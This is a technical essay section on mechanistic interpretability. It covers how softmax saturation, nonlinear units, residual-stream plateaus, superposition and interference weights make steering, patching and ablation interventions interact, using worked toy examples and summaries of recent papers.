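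In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment on a real model that comes close to this example. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say statements typical of a persona, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one. They pushed it toward the persona with up to 128 example answers in the prompt and with a steering vector. To describe its behavior, they used a formula that adds a term for steering strength to a term for the number of examples and passes the sum through the two-option softmax, an S-shaped curve. They then used the fitted formula to predict the probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fit. The predictions correlated with the actual values at 0.98, averaged over five personas.

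The combined effect of steering and examples looks far from additive in probability. A small increase in steering can change the answer abruptly when the examples have already brought the model near the steep part of the curve, but do almost nothing elsewhere. The additivity in log-odds is an empirical result, because the layers after the steering vector could have broken it. However, a high correlation over whole curves does not rule out small interactions, and one of the two manipulations changed the prompt instead of the activations. Bigelow and colleagues interpret the sum as Bayesian updating, in which steering changes the model's prior belief in a concept and examples supply evidence, but any two influences that add to the same logit difference would fit the curve equally well.

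### What a change of scale removes

The final softmax is the network's last step, so measuring the difference between two logits instead of a probability removes every interaction that this softmax creates. Any interaction that remains must come from earlier in the network.

With more than two answers, this works only for the difference between two answers' logits, because the log-odds of one answer against all the others together still contain a sum of exponentials. Suppose the three equal scores in the attention example are output logits. Raising the second and third by 2 each gives a contrast of zero for the difference between the first and second logits, but +0.87 for the log-odds of the first answer against the other two.

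Averaging probabilities over prompts before taking log-odds also brings interactions back. If half the prompts start at log-odds of −6 and half at 0, and each intervention adds 2 to the log-odds on every prompt, the average probabilities are 0.251 with neither intervention, 0.449 with either one and 0.551 with both. Converting these averages to log-odds gives a contrast of −0.48, even though the interventions add exactly on every prompt. Researchers face this problem when they know only how often a behavior occurred across a set of prompts. To avoid it, they need to measure the logit difference on each prompt and then average.

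Changing the output scale also cannot undo a softmax inside the network. In the attention example, suppose the logit difference is ten times the weight on the first token. The contrast in the logit difference is then about 1.8, ten times the contrast in the weight. The interventions' effects do add on the logarithm of the ratio of two attention weights, because that logarithm is the difference between their scores. But the head mixes value vectors by the weights, not by their logarithms, and everything after the head depends on that mix.

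Switching to log-odds can also create an interaction. If the probabilities in the four runs are 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9, the two effects add, but the log-odds are 0, 0.85, 0.85 and 2.20, which give a contrast of 0.50. So a zero contrast alone does not show that a researcher has found the right scale. The reason to use the logit difference is that the final softmax is applied after earlier layers have combined the two interventions, so applying it gives no information about how they did so. Probability is still the relevant quantity for predicting how often a model will do something.

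### How saturation hides an intervention

Suppose a head attends to two tokens, and the first token's score is 8 points higher. Intervention A raises the second token's score by 4, and intervention B lowers the first token's score by 6. The weight on the second token is:

| | B absent | B present |
|---|---|---|
| A absent | 0.0003 | 0.119 |
| A present | 0.018 | 0.881 |

A adds 4 to the log-odds of the second token with or without B. On its own, A moves less than 2% of the head's attention, because the head starts far out on the flat part of the curve. B moves the head to the steep part, where A moves 76% of the attention, about 43 times as much. A researcher who tested A alone might drop it from the study, and one who tested both might wrongly conclude that B switches on a mechanism that A acts on.

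As in the normalization example, the second derivative at the starting point misses the interaction. It predicts a contrast of about 0.008, but the true contrast is +0.74. This estimate is reliable only for pushes too small to bring the head out of saturation, and inserting an activation from another prompt is often a much larger push.

### Queries and keys that gradients miss

Saturation also makes attribution patching inaccurate, because that method uses only the gradient to estimate the effect of inserting an activation. Suppose a token has log-odds of 6, or a weight of 0.998, and inserting a key from another prompt lowers its score by 8. Its weight falls to 0.119, a change of 0.88. The slope at the start is only 0.0025, so the gradient estimate of the change is 0.02.

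*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) found that such errors were common in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one test, the largest model had to name the country that Barcelona is in, and the researchers inserted activations from a matching prompt about Beijing. They ranked components by their true effects and by the gradient estimates. Many queries and keys with large effects ranked far too low in the estimates, and replacing these queries and keys often changed the attention weights considerably.

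The improved method, AtP*, recomputes the softmax instead of approximating it. To estimate the effect of replacing a query, it calculates new attention weights from the other prompt's query and the original keys, then subtracts the old weights. It multiplies each change in weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. It uses a linear approximation only for the steps after the softmax.

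Recomputing every head's weights for every replaced key would be slow on long prompts, but the new weights can be calculated directly from the old weights and the change in score. Replacing one key changes one score, so it shifts the log-odds of that token's weight by exactly the change in the score and leaves the other tokens' weights in the same proportions to one another. For all queries and keys together, the correction takes less compute than two ordinary runs of the model.

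In the Barcelona test, recomputing the softmax produced most of the improvement over plain attribution patching. AtP* also repeats the gradient calculation, blocking one layer's contribution each time, so that positive and negative effects through different layers don't cancel out. Kramár and colleagues recommend both changes for single pairs of prompts. For attention over many prompts they recommend only the recomputed softmax, and for MLP neurons they recommend plain attribution patching.

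The AtP* paper scored the methods by how quickly each one found the most important components, and did not check whether the estimated effect sizes were right. AtP* also does not estimate joint effects, since it replaces one query or key at a time. In the example with interventions A and B, it would correctly report that A alone does almost nothing, but it would not estimate the effect of A and B together.

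The AtP* paper measures effects in log-probability, so the measurement includes the final softmax. The logit difference is linear in the final logits, but it depends on which wrong answer the researcher picks, and a prompt may have several plausible ones. In the paper's checks on the names task, the choice of measure made little difference to how well AtP* ranked components.

One of the methods they compared depends directly on additivity. It patches random sets of components and credits each component with the average effect of the sets that contain it minus the average effect of the sets that don't. They prove that if components interact only in pairs, the expected error for a component is the sum of its interactions with all others, multiplied by the probability of including each component in a set. They kept this probability at 1% or 3% because higher values performed worse.

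### When attention moves to a token with the same content

An intervention can also leave a head's output unchanged when the head isn't saturated. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a head assigns two tokens a weight of 0.5 each and a third almost nothing. The first two tokens have a value of 1 and the third has a value of 0, so the head's output is 1. If a researcher removes the first token's score, softmax moves its weight to the second token, and the output stays at 1. Removing only the second token's score also leaves the output at 1. Removing both sends all the weight to the third token, and the output falls to 0. The contrast is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1, so the whole joint effect is interaction.

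They derive the gradient that corresponds to this. Let gⱼ be the slope of the output with respect to the weight on token j. The slope with respect to that token's score is then

pⱼ · Σₖ pₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

Every term contains a difference between two tokens' contributions. If all the tokens with appreciable weight contribute equally, the slope is almost zero, even when the output depends heavily on them as a group. In the example, the second derivative with respect to the two scores is also almost zero, because the third token's small weight is one of its factors.

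Recomputing the softmax, as AtP* does, correctly leaves this result unchanged, because removing one score has no effect here. Unlike in a saturated head, the gradient correctly estimates the effect of the single intervention, but that effect is a poor guide to the effect of the joint intervention.

Edin and colleagues looked for such cases in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They took the most important 1% of attention weights and kept the cases in which at least two tokens had a weight above 0.01 and all those tokens contributed nearly equally. They found an average of 65 to 1,200 cases per input, depending on the model and dataset. Removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. The number of cases depends on the thresholds, and they selected cases in which the formula predicts this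 pattern. The experiment therefore shows that the pattern is common in real models, but it doesn't measure what fraction of all interactions between attention scores the pattern explains.

Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) is designed to estimate the joint effect from a single gradient calculation. It recomputes the softmax with all scores divided by 2, which spreads the weight over more tokens, so that their contributions are less likely to be equal. It also holds the normalization denominator fixed and halves gradients wherever the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. On a benchmark that measures how much of a model's performance the top-ranked connections recover, GIM averaged 2.13. Plain attribution patching scored 0.93, and the best other method with results for every task scored 1.56. GIM showed no advantage over that method on a second measure, which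 ignores whether a component helps or hurts.

GIM's softmax change contributed little in a related test, which ranked input tokens and measured how much the output fell as the top-ranked ones were removed. On one set of yes-or-no questions, leaving out the softmax change lowered the score by at most 0.06 in five models, and raised it in two of them. Leaving out the halving lowered the score by 0.24 to 0.50. GIM's results are therefore weak evidence about how much softmax redistribution matters.

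GIM also assumes that an intervention changes all the interacting scores at once. Edin and colleagues call this assumption naive, since an intervention that changes only one of the scores has the small effect given by the ordinary gradient. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared GIM's estimates with the effects of patching single attention heads. GIM was less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On the names task in GPT-2, its error was 55%, compared with 18% for attribution patching. They note that GIM was built for a different purpose, and they trace most of attribution patching's error to how later layers respond.

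A newer method, from Zhang, Zheng and Wang's *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), corrects gradient estimates without modeling the softmax. It patches a small sample of components, measures the errors in their gradient estimates, and shifts the remaining estimates by the median error. This works because errors on the same prompt tend to have the same sign. For MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, the method lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same computing time on exact measurements of the components with the largest estimates. Learning each attention head's typical error from earlier prompts instead reduced the error in its average effect on a fact-completion task by 75% to 79%. Zhang and colleagues estimate only the effects of changing one component at a time, and they caution that getting these right does not guarantee an accurate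 account of what happens when several components change together.

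## Saturating units and the response of later layers

Softmax and normalization make quantities interact because those quantities share a denominator. A single neuron can make its inputs interact without one, because it applies a nonlinear function to their sum, so the effect of one input depends on how much the others contribute. The layers after an intervention can also act together like one large neuron, with a threshold that no single neuron sets.

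### Thresholds and ceilings in one unit

Suppose a unit computes tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, and its input is 0 before any intervention. Interventions A and B each raise the input by 1. The output is 0 with neither, 0.76 with either one alone and 0.96 with both, so the interaction contrast is 0.96 − 0.76 − 0.76 + 0 = −0.56. The contrast is negative because the first intervention takes the output most of the way to its limit of 1, so the second adds only 0.20.

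A ReLU, which computes max(0, x), has a threshold instead of a ceiling. If its input rests at −1 and each push raises it by 0.8, the input is −0.2 with one push and 0.6 with both. The output is therefore 0 with no push or only one, and 0.6 with both, so the contrast is +0.6. An experimenter who tried each push alone would conclude that neither has any effect.

The sign depends on where the unit sits before the interventions. Here are the same two pushes of 1 on a tanh unit at three resting inputs:

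| Resting input | Neither | Either one | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.96 | −0.76 | 0 | +0.56 |
| −1 | −0.76 | 0 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.96 | −0.56 |

The second derivative at the resting input predicts the wrong contrast in all three rows. At −2 it predicts +0.14, a quarter of the true value. At −1 it predicts +0.64, although the true contrast is zero, and at 0 it predicts zero, although the true contrast is −0.56.

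Ablating one input at a time can also miss inputs that matter when a unit is saturated. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network with two inputs whose output stops rising once the inputs sum to 1. When both inputs are 1, the gradient is zero and setting either input to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero lowers it to 0. The paper's method, DeepLIFT, compares the output with its value on a reference input and divides the difference among the inputs. With a reference of zero, each input here gets 0.5. These scores correctly give both inputs credit, but they do not reveal the interaction, because two inputs that simply added 0.5 each would get the same scores.

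Most language models use smoother functions. With GELU, the rounded version of ReLU in GPT-2, the two pushes of 0.8 from −1 give a contrast of +0.45 instead of +0.6. Llama and Qwen models use gated neurons, which compute two weighted sums of the layer's input, pass one through a smooth curve and multiply the results. When both of the multiplied numbers change, the interaction equals the product of the changes, as in the x·y example. To account for this, *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) proposes applying one intervention and then recomputing the gradient for the other. Suppose both numbers start at 3, and the first intervention adds 1 to one while the second adds 2 to the other. The original gradient predicts that the first intervention raises the product by 3. The gradient recomputed after the second intervention predicts the correct increase of 5.

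### Plateaus that sharpen with depth

Whole networks have thresholds too. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" in place of "very". They recorded the last token's activation after the first layer for each prompt, moved from one activation to the other in 50 steps, and ran the rest of the model from each point. The output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. For prompts with similar meanings, such as one with a cloud of "mist" and one with a cloud of "dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate.

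They repeated the test with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in OLMo and Qwen2 models of up to 7 billion parameters. The jump was sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training. Untrained models gave nearly straight lines, so the plateaus do not follow from the architecture alone.

Experiments on GPT-2 Large in 2025 traced which parts of the network produce this shape. The experimenters also used texts that differ only in the last token, but moved between the two activations along an arc so that the vector did not become unusually short on the way. If A and B are the outputs for the original texts and x is the output at a given step, they plotted

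‖x − A‖ / (‖x − A‖ + ‖x − B‖)

which goes from 0 to 1. A straight line means that the output moves steadily from A to B. For pairs with a plateau, each additional layer between the interpolation and the measurement flattened the ends of the curve and steepened the middle. This happened wherever in the model the experimenters started, although early layers had a stronger effect than late ones.

Holding the output of every attention layer at its average over all the steps changed the curves only slightly. Doing the same to the MLP layers instead removed the plateaus. Softmax could in principle have produced plateaus, since attention weights level off at 0 and 1, but in this model the MLP layers were necessary and largely sufficient to produce them.

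The plateaus also appeared, with almost identical curves, in the version of GPT-2 Large from which Baroni and colleagues had removed LayerNorm. However, that model was first trained with LayerNorm, and its MLP layers may have taken over some of LayerNorm's function during fine-tuning. In the original model, the norm of the residual stream decreases near the jump, so normalization amplifies changes there.

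A chain of simple layers shows how such sharpening would affect two interventions. Each layer replaces its input x with tanh(2x), so successive layers drive negative values toward −0.96 and positive values toward 0.96. The initial value is −0.8, and interventions A and B each add 0.5 before the first layer. Either intervention alone leaves the value below zero, but both together raise it above zero.

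| Layers passed | Effect of one push | Effect of both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.385 | 1.302 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.160 | 1.592 | 1.27 |
| 4 | 0.007 | 1.894 | 1.88 |

At the layer where the two pushes are applied, their effects add exactly. Four layers later, either push alone has almost no effect, and nearly all of the joint effect is interaction. If each push is increased to 1.0, either one alone is enough to cross zero, and the interaction contrast after four layers is −1.87. The distance to the boundary therefore determines the sign of the interaction, as it does in a single unit.

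The interactions are inferred from the plateaus, because neither the 2024 nor the 2025 experiments applied two separate interventions. They followed one path between two texts and measured how much the whole output changed, not the score of a particular answer.

### Steering across a boundary

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) connects plateaus to steering. They moved activations around circles in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B and measured how fast the output of the next few layers changed. They usually found a barrier, a stretch where the output changes quickly, between two activations from real text, but not between synthetic vectors with the same average and covariance as real activations. They argue that steering works by moving an activation across a barrier into another region.

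To test this idea, they steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese and adjusted the vector's strength for each token, so that the activation landed at the point beyond the barrier where the output changed most slowly. On web text, the model's top choice was Chinese 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength. On Wikipedia text, the figures were 69.1% and 68.1%. These gains are consistent but small, so they support the account but don't show that barriers explain most of steering's effect.

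If the account is right, a second steering vector could move the activation closer to a barrier or farther from it, and so change whether the first vector works. Finlayson and colleagues did not test pairs of vectors for this effect.

They found two regions in Llama 3 8B Instruct that correspond to refusing and complying. Pushing only the first token of the response into the refusal region made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue. Such an abrupt switch is, by itself, poor evidence that a drive to refuse overrode a drive to help. The same method finds separate regions for English and Chinese, and Janiak and colleagues found a jump between prompts ending in "very" and "in", though neither case involves competing drives.

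### Two pushes against one plateau

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) pushed activations in two directions at once. They built directions for concepts such as wealth and gender from contrasting prompts, kept pairs that were nearly perpendicular, and made them exactly perpendicular. In Gemma-2-9B, they rotated the activation after an early layer toward one direction, the other, or a mixture of the two, and recorded the angle at which the change in the output near the end of the model passed a threshold.

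Let r₁ and r₂ be the two parts of a mixed push, each as a fraction of the push that would cross the threshold alone. The points at which mixtures crossed it fitted the curve

r₁ᵖ + r₂ᵖ = 1

with a median p of 2.30 over 318 pairs of concept directions. For an equal mixture this gives r = 2^(−1/p), or 0.74. Two pushes that each reach only 74% of their own threshold can thus break the plateau together. For random directions p was about 2, which lowers the figure to 71%. If each direction had a fully independent threshold, p would be infinite and the figure would be 100%. Five other models also gave values of p above 2 for concept directions.

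The experiment measures how far the output moves, though, so the exponent is not an interaction contrast. Suppose a linear network turns one push into a change of length 3 and the other into a perpendicular change of length 4. The joint change has length 5, so the contrast in distance is 5 − 3 − 4 = −2, even though the output vectors add exactly. Such a network would also give p = 2. The experiment shows that two pushes can cross a threshold together and that mixtures of concept directions are slightly less effective than the pure directions. It did not measure how the pushes combine in a particular logit.

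Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret values above 2 as a sign that the network suppresses noise while letting real features through. They acknowledge that plateaus could instead reflect a more general robustness learned in training.

### Local and whole-network curvature

The errors of attribution patching, which treats the network as linear, show how much curvature an intervention meets on its way to the output. Zhang and Wang write the error for a patch that changes an activation by δ as

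true effect − estimate = ½δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

Here H is the Hessian of the final score with respect to the patched activation, so it accounts for how every later layer responds. The remainder Φ shrinks with the cube of the patch size. Differentiating the gradient again gives the product Hδ without computing H itself, and takes about three times as much compute as attribution patching.

Adding the term ½δᵀHδ to the estimate removed 72% to 90% of the error for attention heads in four models with 124 million to 2 billion parameters. In a matched comparison on Pythia-410M, it lowered the error for heads from 4.4% to 1.0%, whereas AtP*, which mainly corrects for softmax, lowered it to 2.9%. The correction can still fail when patches are large. On the names task in Pythia-410M, it overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%. Dividing the patch into five steps and correcting each one reduced the error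 to 18%.

Zhang and Wang then asked whether the nonlinearity at a patched neuron could predict the error. For a neuron with input z and activation function g, the local curvature is g″(z). The curvature of the whole network with respect to z was 2 to 66 times larger, and the correlation between the two was 0.04. Correcting the estimates with g″(z) raised their errors above 750%.

These numbers do not mean that the neuron's own curve is unimportant. Let a = g(z) be the neuron's output and M the final score. The chain rule gives

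d²M/dz² = M″(a)·g′(z)² + M′(a)·g″(z)

In d²M/dz², the local curvature g″(z) is multiplied by M′(a), the effect of the neuron's output on the score, which differs from neuron to neuron. Comparing d²M/dz² with g″(z) alone omits this factor, so the correlation could be close to zero even if the term M′(a)g″(z) dominated.

Other results from the same paper suggest that the second term does matter. In Pythia-2.8B the median error was 35% for patches to a neuron's input, but only 6% for patches to its output. In Pythia-410M it was 35% and 4%. Inserting the other prompt's value just before the activation function has exactly the same effect on the rest of the run as inserting it just after. The gradient estimates differ only because the input estimate has to pass through the activation function. For single neurons, most of the error therefore seems to arise at the activation function. Attention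 heads and the residual stream have no such function at the point of the patch, so their error must come from later computation.

### Why the neighboring nonlinearity is a poor guide

A nonlinearity that makes one intervention hard to estimate need not make two interventions interact. Suppose A changes the input of one neuron and B changes the input of another neuron in the same layer. Let a and b be the neurons' outputs, and z₁ and z₂ their inputs. The mixed derivative is

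∂²M/∂z₁∂z₂ = (∂²M/∂a∂b)·g′(z₁)·g′(z₂)

The local curvature g″ does not appear. The activation functions determine how much each output changes, and later computation determines whether those changes interact. This holds for large changes too. Two strongly curved neurons do not interact if the network only adds their outputs, as in x² + y². If the outputs are x and y but a later unit computes tanh(x + y), raising both from 0 to 1 gives an interaction of −0.56, as in the first example.

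Local nonlinearities matter more when both interventions reach the same unit, as two steering vectors usually do. But the next MLP layer contains thousands of units, and their interactions can cancel. If two ReLUs each produce a contrast of +0.6 and the network subtracts one output from the other, the net contrast is zero. Counting the units that switch on or off is also an unreliable way to estimate the combined effect. Janiak and colleagues found that hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign on the way from one prompt to another, while the output typically crossed just one boundary.

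Transformers compiled from short written programs are another example of this. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured how each component in 129 such models interacts with everything that bypasses it. In 99 of them, every interaction was below 0.00001. These models have nonlinear layers, but they separate their variables more cleanly than trained models do. Each variable has its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so an interaction can arise only where a later operation uses both the patched variable and something else that the change of prompt affected.

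### The terms that joint patches add

Patching components i and j together adds a cross term, δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, to the effects of the separate patches. Hᵢⱼ holds the mixed second derivatives for the two components, so the cross term is the same quantity that approximates the interaction between two small pushes. Measuring each component alone cannot determine it. For example, starting from x = y = 0, the functions (x + y)², x² + y² and (x − y)² respond identically when only x or only y changes. When both increase by 1, the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects by +2, 0 and −2, respectively.

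Zhang and Wang patch one component at a time, which suits their aim of ranking components, and leave out the cross terms. They note that the computation needed for every cross term grows with the square of the number of components. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small, for example, form 10,296 pairs. Zhang and Wang's results therefore show that later layers make the response to a single patch nonlinear, but not how often this nonlinearity makes two patches interact, or whether the interaction is positive or negative.

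Finding such interactions requires measuring pairs directly. Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Structure is not mechanism*, studied unusually active rows in the output matrices of MLP layers, where each row controls what the layer writes to one coordinate of the residual stream. Across 22 models of text and DNA, they tested whether the concentration of a row's weights in a single direction predicted the damage from ablating it, and found a correlation of 0.07. In DNABERT-2, a DNA model, ablating two particular rows together consistently did more damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each alone. The model is trained to fill in hidden stretches of DNA, so competing drives are an unlikely explanation for this interaction.

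## Superposition: when feature directions overlap

Superposition makes two interventions more likely to reach the same nonlinear unit, where they can interact. A feature is a property of the input, such as "is written in French", that a network represents as a direction in its activations. A 256-dimensional space can hold at most 256 mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that represents more than 256 features in that space must let some of their directions overlap. This overlap is called superposition. When a later layer reads one feature, it also picks up part of the features that overlap with it, an unwanted effect called interference.

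The overlaps can be small, but 4,096 directions in 256 dimensions always have a typical overlap (the root mean square of their cosines) of at least 0.06. At that value, a readout of one feature picks up about 6% of each of the other active features. If four others are active at equal strength and their contributions have random signs, the total error is typically 12% of the signal. With a hundred, it is 60%. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input.

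### Two features in one dimension

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review a toy model from 2022 that shows how a network can cope with overlap. It takes a list of feature values x and computes

h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W compresses the list into a shorter vector h, and each column of W is one feature's direction. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with each feature's direction, which gives a readout of that feature. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is therefore how much of feature j leaks into the readout of feature i. The bias b shifts the readouts, and ReLU sets negative ones to zero. Training adjusts W and b to bring x′ as close to x as possible.

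In the smallest case, two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions, so h = x₁ − x₂. With b = 0, the readout of feature 1 is:

| Features on | True value | Linear readout | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The linear readout is wrong whenever feature 2 is on. ReLU corrects the error when feature 2 is on alone, but not when both features are on, because they then cancel in h. This is a worthwhile trade-off if both are rarely on together. Shi and colleagues note that as the features become sparser, a ReLU readout recovers nearly all the variance of both, while every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

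The interaction contrast for the linear readout is 0 − 1 − (−1) + 0 = 0. After ReLU it is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1. So the ReLU that lets the model store two features in one dimension also makes them interact.

With more features, the interaction can be positive. Toy models sometimes arrange five features in two dimensions as a pentagon, where neighboring directions have a cosine of 0.31 and the others −0.81. A bias of −0.31 removes the interference between neighbors but also reduces a true value of 1 to 0.69. An inactive feature's readout stays at 0 when one of its neighbors is active, but rises to 0.31 when both are. The neighbors' own readouts fall to 0 because they point in nearly opposite directions, so the output shows only the inactive feature.

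### Cross-talk without interaction

Two vectors added to the same activation never interact in a linear readout, whatever the angle between them. If their directions overlap, though, each push alone also changes the readout of the other feature, an effect called cross-talk. Suppose a direction for honesty and a direction for eagerness to please have a cosine of 0.6. A push of 5 along the honesty direction then changes a linear readout of eagerness by 3, whether or not the experimenter also pushes eagerness. A researcher can therefore find cross-talk with a single intervention.

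An interaction between two additive pushes requires a nonlinear reader. If a unit applies a curved function g to w·x, the overlap between the activation x and the direction w that the unit reads, the mixed second derivative for pushes along directions a and b is

g″(w·x)·(w·a)·(w·b)

The interaction depends on whether the unit's reading direction w overlaps with both a and b, not on the cosine between them. Two perpendicular pushes interact if a curved unit reads both, as in the earlier example of max(0, x + y − 1), while two pushes with a cosine of 0.6 do not interact in a unit whose reading direction is perpendicular to one of them. Superposition matters because, when many features share few dimensions, a unit can hardly read one feature without picking up others.

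Perpendicular directions are therefore not necessarily independent. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that intervening on one direction can affect another even when the two are perpendicular.

### Ablating two overlapping directions

Directional ablation is different, because the amount it removes depends on the vector it receives. Two ablations can therefore interact even when everything after them is linear.

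Let a and b be directions of length one with cosine c. Ablating a turns x into x − (a·x)a. This also takes away some of the overlap with b, which falls from b·x to b·x − c(a·x). Ablating b next removes only what is left of that overlap, and the result is

x − (a·x)a − (b·x)b + c(a·x)b

Without the last term, the two ablations would simply add. Reading the four runs along w, everything else cancels and

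interaction contrast = c(a·x)(w·b)

If the experimenter ablates b first, the same steps give c(b·x)(w·a). This generally differs from the result of ablating a first, so the order of the ablations changes the interaction.

For example, let x = (5, 5), a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), which gives c = 0.6, and let the readout be the second entry. It starts at 5. Ablating a alone leaves it at 5, and ablating b alone lowers it to −0.6. There are at least four ways to remove both:

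| Method | Vector left | Readout | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| a first, then b | (−2.4, 1.8) | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| b first, then a | (0, −0.6) | −0.6 | 0 |
| Remove the whole plane that contains a and b | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.6 |
| Subtract both parts as measured in the original x | (−4.2, −0.6) | −0.6 | 0 |

Only the third method leaves no overlap with either direction. Ablating a and then b reintroduces a component of −2.4 along a. The fourth method is additive by construction, but it removes the shared part twice and leaves a strong negative overlap with both directions.

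A researcher who ablates an honesty direction and then an eagerness direction could find a large contrast, but find none after reversing the order, even if the model's computation involves no tradeoff between honesty and eagerness. Ablations in different layers take effect in the order of the layers. If the directions are perpendicular, c is zero and this source of interaction disappears, although later nonlinear layers can still produce an interaction.

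Combining addition and ablation has a similar result. Adding s·a and then ablating b gives a contrast of −s·c·(w·b), because the ablation removes the part of the added vector that lies along b. Ablating b first and then adding s·a gives a contrast of zero.

### Interference weights

Overlap affects the connections between features as well as the features themselves. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) treat the same toy model as a circuit whose task is to pass every feature on unchanged. The product WᵀW then holds the "virtual weights", which are the effects of each feature on each output through the narrow vector h. Ideally this matrix would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Superposition puts nonzero interference weights in off-diagonal entries, connecting unrelated features.

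They give two definitions of interference. Under the first, it is the difference between the actual weights and the ideal ones. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it lowers the model's loss or leaves it unchanged. Both definitions give the same result in the example with two features in one dimension. The ideal weight from feature 2 to output 1 is 0, the actual weight is −1, and setting it to 0 corrects the case where both features are on. The results differ for a useful weight that training has left too small. If the ideal weight is 1 and the actual weight is 0.7, the missing 0.3 is interference under the first definition. Under the second, none of the weight is interference, because removing it would raise the loss.

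Olah and colleagues put 100 features, each active 2% of the time, into 20 dimensions and trained two models from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive in both models, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a second experiment, with a more complicated target circuit and 128 features in 16 dimensions, the useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so dropping the small weights would not separate them. The researchers call all of this preliminary.

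### Interference in a one-layer language model

Nicholas Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for the same thing in a one-layer transformer trained on real text. The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, a 256-dimensional residual stream and about 2.9 million parameters. It has no normalization, so a shared denominator cannot explain any of their findings.

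They replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate the layer. The transcoder uses 4,096 features that are easier to interpret than neurons. Then they multiplied out the matrices along every path between tokens, positions, features and output logits. This gave about 331 million virtual weights, more than a hundred times the model's number of parameters.

The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which appears in capitals in the titles of scientific papers. After "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". The direct path from the current token and its position favors " Mrs", attention favors "ely", and the MLP favors "ATION". But all three give "E" a fairly high score, so it has the highest total when the model adds the scores together.

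The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the logits is for "utions", which would continue the text as "INutions". In the training text, "utions" never follows "IN". Weights were scored in two ways to find out whether ones like this matter.

A weight's effectiveness estimates how far the model's output distribution would move if the weight were removed. If *a* lists what the weight adds to each logit and *p* lists the model's probabilities, effectiveness is half the variance of *a* under *p*, averaged over the training text. A weight that adds 2 to the logit of a token with a probability of 30% scores ½ × 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 on that input. For a token with a probability of 0.1%, the same addition scores 0.002. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if it only raises the logits of very unlikely tokens.

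A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the experimenters remove it, so a harmful weight has a negative score.

The weight to "utions" was harmful and about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size moved "E" to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often. Size isn't always misleading, since the largest weights from a feature for Chinese text pointed to pieces of Chinese characters and were among the most helpful.

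In a sample of 1,111 weights from across the model, the most effective ones were all helpful. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed at moderate effectiveness, and the least effective weights made no difference. Removing the least effective 70% of all virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (natural-log units), from about 3.3. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07 nats. But the remaining 15% is about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Nearly half of the weights in a larger sample helped at least slightly on average. The researchers conclude that removing interference will not reduce this model to a few readable connections unless someone finds a better set of features.

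The direct path from tokens to logits is the most informative part for interventions because it is linear. The effects of two interference weights on that path add exactly in the logits. These weights are cross-talk in the sense above, and they can interact only once softmax turns the logits into probabilities or a loss. The other paths pass through attention or the MLP, where interference can also cause interactions in the logits.

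The effectiveness scores also describe behavior on ordinary text. In a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers had found many virtual weights that went unused over millions of tokens because the two features they connect were never active together. A steering vector can activate features in combinations that text never produces, so a weight that has no effect on ordinary text may affect the result of a steering experiment.

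### Combining steering vectors

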